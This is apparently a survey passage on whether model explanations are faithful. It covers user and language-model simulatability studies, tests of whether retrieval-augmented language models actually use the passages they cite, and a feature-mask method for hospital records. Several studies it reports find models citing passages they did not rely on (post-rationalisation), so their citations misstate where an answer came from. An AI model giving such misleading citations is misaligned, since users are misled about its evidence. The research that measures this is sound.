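| Model and explanation | Correct guesses | Average confidence reduction in the test | Answers reversed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
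| Linear model, none | 53.1% | 5.9 points | 15.0% |
| Linear model, its weights | 54.5% | 8.9 points | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| BERT, weights of the imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| BERT, weights and word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

No explanation reliably improved participants' guesses, not even the exact weights of a linear model. Participants did do better while they could see the weights, reversing 36.7% of answers compared with 8.2% without them. Arora and colleagues describe the three-point gain in the test as statistically significant, but their estimated interval of −0.2 to 6.0 points includes zero.

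The word lists had the clearest lasting effect. Participants who saw them reversed far more of BERT's answers in the test but were no better at guessing what BERT would answer. They had evidently learned some words that push the model in one direction, but not how it weighs all the words in a review. A rationale could easily leave users with the same partial knowledge.

Earlier studies also had mostly negative results. According to Arora and colleagues, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five explanation methods and found that none clearly helped people predict a text classifier's output on new cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people could predict the output of a linear model of property prices when it used two features but not when it used eight.

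These findings matter for CENs because they also explain their answers with linear weights. Nobody seems to have published a user study of CENs. In their case studies, Al-Shedivat and colleagues measured accuracy and inspected the weights themselves. They cite human studies by Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, to support the idea that people can understand simple linear models.

The study of hotel reviews is the closest substitute, but CEN users have a different task. A user who sees the weights for a case can calculate the effect of changing an attribute without remembering earlier cases. Predicting a CEN's answer for a new satellite image is harder than predicting an ordinary linear model's, because the user also has to anticipate the weights. Users might manage the Uganda model's two sets of weights, but its survey had 65 variables, and people had already failed with eight.

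*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) showed participants something closer to what a CEN user sees. They first classified 20 beer reviews and 20 news items without help. They then saw how much each concept contributed to the choice between classes, and predicted the model's output. But if the contributions all favour one class, a participant can predict the output without learning anything that applies to the next text.

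### Language models as observers

User studies are slow and expensive, so many recent experiments replace the person with a language model. *ConSim* (2025) gives this observer a description of the task and sometimes a general explanation of the model, followed by examples of the model's predictions. The observer then predicts the model's answers on new texts, and its accuracy is the simulatability score.

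In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated this protocol and found that the observers often seemed to solve the original task themselves. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so an observer that always gave the true label would score 0.5. On several datasets, observers scored above 0.7 without any examples or explanations, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts misled them. Adding explanations raised scores only slightly.

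*ConSim* tried to prevent this by replacing class names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0". Poché and colleagues then tested an empty explanation that only named the predicted class, so that "Class_0" appeared next to "surgeon". It beat every real explanation method because it revealed the hidden names. Their observer models had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so larger models might make better use of explanations.

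Another experiment, in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared selected words with selected sentences, using 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. The observer, GPT-5-mini, saw a smaller model's answer to one question and had to predict its answer to another about the same passage. A post-hoc method identified the parts of the passage that mattered most to the first answer. When the observer was told the most important sentence, its predictions exactly matched the smaller model's answers more often, by 10 to 17 percentage points depending on the model. Telling it the most important word changed the match rate by between −1.1 and 0.6 points.

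The model's own step-by-step reasoning helped more, raising the observer's score by 18 to 24 points. But much of that help was not specific to the model. Llama 3's reasoning raised the score by 24.0 points for Llama 3 itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. It mostly helped the observer answer questions about the passage.

It is doubtful whether such scores apply to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a trained model as its observer because earlier work found a positive correlation with human judgements of usefulness. A direct comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) is less encouraging. Observers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a variation of the question, first without its written explanation and then with it.

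The explanations raised the accuracy of two language-model observers by an average of about 15 and 31 percentage points across three explained models. These observers could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. The accuracy of 28 human participants rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. A language-model observer agreed with the participants' guesses about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips.

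Meanwhile, the participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some changed a correct prediction because of a convincing detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred from this that GPT-4 would also judge police officers to be in danger.

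## When a language model points to its evidence

Many systems built on large language models answer questions from passages that a search engine has found, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, and cite a passage after each sentence. Like a rationale, a citation marks a small part of the input, and users will probably assume the answer came from it. Whether they are right depends on what text the model had been given when it answered.

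In one design, a first step selects passages and a language model answers from those alone. This is a select-then-predict model on a larger scale, so the language model cannot use the passages left out, but the choice of passages may itself encode the answer. In the other design, the model reads every passage and cites its evidence as it writes, so even passages it doesn't cite may have influenced the answer.

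### Answering from the selected passages alone

*XHotpotQA* (2026) tests pipelines of the first kind on questions that combine facts from several documents in different languages. The best pipeline scored 51.62 for its answers, but 40.49 on a joint score that also requires the right supporting sentences. So some good answers came without the sentences that annotators had marked. *XHotpotQA* acknowledges that the annotators may have missed other valid evidence.

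Another possible reason is that the model remembers the answer from training. If a language model is asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and given a plot summary that never names the actor, it could still answer "Heath Ledger". The exclusion guarantee would hold, since the model had no other passage, but the answer would not have come from the passage. A film-review classifier can't do this with a new review, because it has no memory of the opinion in it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, found that for 220 of 425 claims, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, could produce the relevant number or date without any passages.

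Encoding is less of a concern if the selector and the predictor are general-purpose models that were never trained together. But a language model used as a selector can still work out the answer first and then pass on only the passages that support it, as the disguised selector of Zheng and colleagues does.

Exclusion can also make answers worse. *VeriCite* (2025) normally combines an initial answer with statements from separately selected evidence. Using only those statements reduced answer quality more than citation quality.

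Some methods resemble this design but leave the full text available to the model. *SelfElicit* (2025) uses a model's attention weights to find evidence sentences, then highlights them in the full text, which the model rereads before answering. A model asked to quote evidence before answering can also still use the rest of the document. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), quoting first and answering first gave scores within about five points of each other on five datasets.

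### Planting words from the answer

A user can check whether a cited passage supports a sentence, but not whether the model used it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a faithful citation as one to a passage that the model had retrieved, that supports the statement, and that had a causal effect on it. A model may instead answer from memory and then cite a passage that happens to match, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. When asked for the capital of Germany, a model could cite the same sentence about Berlin whether it used that sentence or answered from memory.

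Researchers tested whether a language model cites a document because its wording matches the answer. Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model designed to give cited answers, first answered questions from Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a cited phrase, usually two to four tokens long, to the end of another document and ran the model again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else.

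These rates lack a control. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added one by measuring how often a model cites the same passage when nobody has planted anything in it. For passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited the passage somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time after planting. Without planting, the rate was 100%, so the high rates came from how the researchers had picked the passages.

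In the main test, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B five passages per question and added four words to a passage that its answer had not cited. The citation moved to that passage for about 13% of claims across three question sets based on Wikipedia (14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8%) and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. The control rate was zero. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

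Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The agents' citations moved about as often as the original model's. The only statistically significant difference was that one agent did three points worse on the web pages. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so it doesn't rule out a small improvement. Khan and Bhuyan also gave the agents fixed passages, although the agents had learned to search for their own.

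The rates are well below the 57% for Command R+, but the studies used different models, prompts and phrases, and the earlier one counted only answers that repeated the phrase. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage may just be following the instruction to use the passages, since the altered passage does contain the claim's words. The test also concerns only the citation, which could have moved whether the model read the actor's name in the article or remembered it.

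### Deleting a passage

A more direct test of influence is to delete the cited passage and ask again. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, remove each of ten passages in turn and calculate

influence = 0.8 · (1 − overlap of the answers' words) + 0.2 · (1 − overlap of the citations),

where overlap is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in both versions. If the citations stay the same and the word overlap is one half, the influence is 0.4.

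In Faizan and Alharthi's example, a small model was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered yes, and its citations matched the evidence annotators had marked. But removing one of the cited passages had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited passages changed the output noticeably. The score for these changes also counts harmless rewording, and the threshold for calling a passage "influential" adjusts to each question so that roughly half of the passages reach it. Faizan and Alharthi did not run deletions on their full set of 7,405 questions because it would have taken too much computing, so they can't estimate how common such cases are.

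An answer that stays the same after a passage is removed is also hard to interpret. The model may have used the passage originally, then found the same fact in another passage or fallen back on memory. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) found signs of this fallback. As the researchers removed more evidence, the model's internal values shifted towards those it had when it judged a claim with no evidence. The shift was small on a set of scientific claims, where the measure of alignment rose from 0.427 to 0.456.

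### Changing a fact in every passage

Abbas and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by replacing a fact instead of deleting it. They change a date or number in all the retrieved passages and ask the question again. If the model gives the false value, it relied on the passages. If it gives the original value, it must have used its memory, because that value no longer appears in the passages or the question. The edit has to include titles. An earlier version of the test changed "2016" in an article but left the title "2016 Summer Olympics", which roughly doubled the apparent use of memory.

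The smallest Qwen2.5 model drew 1.2% of its answers from memory, compared with 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter version, 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still included a citation.

These rates depend on how believable the false value is. With Qwen2.5-7B, moving a date by two to five years gave a rate of 4.6%, while moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. A model may use a passage when its date is reasonable and reject it when the date is absurd, so the rates don't directly measure how often memory produces ordinary answers. In 140 cases, the largest Qwen model gave an unanticipated kind of response in which it reported the false value, gave the true one and objected to the source. The 13.3% rate counts these as answers from the passages, and leaving them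 out would raise it to 20%.

Deletion tests did poorly at identifying which answers the model gave from memory. Removing one passage at a time gave an AUC of 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing. A standard program for checking whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance. This was partly because the program was weak, since the cited passage had been changed to contain a different date and a good checker would have detected the contradiction. With unaltered passages, even a perfect checker could not tell whether the model had remembered a fact or read it, because there would be no contradiction to detect.

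Other evidence suggests that models usually use the passages. Qwen2.5-7B followed the altered passages for 191 of the 220 claims it could have answered from memory. When *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) gave models wrong passages on questions they could answer correctly on their own, a Qwen model got only 8.2% right and a Llama model 12.0%. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier that reads a model's internal values attributed 87.1% of answers to the passages when either the passages or the model's memory would have been enough. But a model can depend on the passages as a group and still cite the wrong one.

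In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) applied a similar substitution to law. Seven open models had to name the legal authority behind a verdict, and named the correct one in 67% to 100% of their outputs. The researchers then kept the facts of each case and swapped the authority, for instance asking about torture instead of privacy. For cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, 30% to 77% of verdicts changed, depending on the model and the pair of authorities. An unchanged verdict is not always a fault, since the same facts can violate both rights or neither. On a third dataset, at most 22% of verdicts changed, but there the researchers only replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text, which the models could use without the name.

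### Whether citing depends on answering

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for the computation that produces a citation. They ran the model on simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation or to end the sentence.

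The decision relied heavily on whether the subject of the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal values at the answer were not among those that influenced it most. Strengthening the components involved in citing by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. Citing can therefore happen partly in parallel with answering, which would explain why planted words can change a citation without changing the answer. The detailed analysis covers one model and short questions built from a single template, so other models may work differently.

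Larger models may be better at identifying their evidence. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text to change their own decision, and larger models succeeded more often. But when models were asked to give a rationale first, their edits looked more human and were less faithful. According to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), Fayyaz and colleagues found in 2024 that post-hoc scores for individual words were more faithful than explanations that models gave when asked.

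*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit such explanations, partly because asking a model for an explanation may change its decision. That possible change matters if an auditor asks for evidence from a system that normally answers without it. It matters less if the system always cites evidence, because users then receive the same answer that was written with the citations.

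### A mask over patient records

*TEFM* (Hou, Sha and colleagues, 2026) selects features of structured records instead of passages. Its language model predicts whether a hospital patient died during the last admission. A patient's history is nearly 4,000 tokens long as text, so a separate network compresses each admission into a vector and then into three codes. The language model learns to predict from these codes. Qwen3-1.7B was right for 82.1% of patients using about 35 tokens, compared with 82.9% using the full text.

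To explain a prediction, another network reads the record x and gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1. Training these weights z through the language model itself would be slow, and the codes block ordinary gradients. Hou and colleagues therefore train a small surrogate classifier g to imitate the language model's predictions. With E for the network that produces the compressed vector, training minimises

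‖E(x ⊙ z) − E(x)‖² + KL(g(E(x)) ‖ g(E(x ⊙ z))) + 0.1 · (sum of the weights).

The first term keeps the compressed vector close to the original, the second keeps the surrogate's prediction the same (KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities), and the third favours short selections. After training, the method keeps only the features with the highest weights and computes new codes from them. The table shows accuracy with these codes.

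| Features chosen by | 5% kept | 10% kept | 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEFM | 74.7% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| TEFM without the first term | 71.8% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| SHAP, a post-hoc method | 70.5% | 74.3% | 80.4% |
| Chance | 54.9% | 60.4% | 65.0% |

TEFM finds useful features, especially when it can keep only a few. But the mask is a post-hoc explanation. The language model made its original prediction from codes computed from the whole record, so the exclusion guarantee does not apply. The language model also has no direct part in choosing the features, because the first term measures what is useful for the compression network and the second measures what is useful for the surrogate. The rationale can therefore include a feature that matters for compression but that the language model does not use, or omit one that the language model relies on if the surrogate has not learned to use it.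 The surrogate also takes in the vector before the compression network rounds it to codes, so it receives detail that the language model does not.

The accuracy figures compare the language model's answers with what happened to the patients, not with its own answers from the full record. If it is right for 82.1% of patients from the full record and for 74.7% from 5% of the features, its two sets of answers could agree for as few as 57% of patients or as many as 93%. Counting how often they agree would better test whether the selected features are enough to reproduce the model's decisions.

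Hou and colleagues also compare some rationales with the medical literature. For one patient who died, the selected features included severe sepsis, acute respiratory failure and mechanical ventilation. These conditions make death more likely, but that doesn't show that the language model based its prediction on them.
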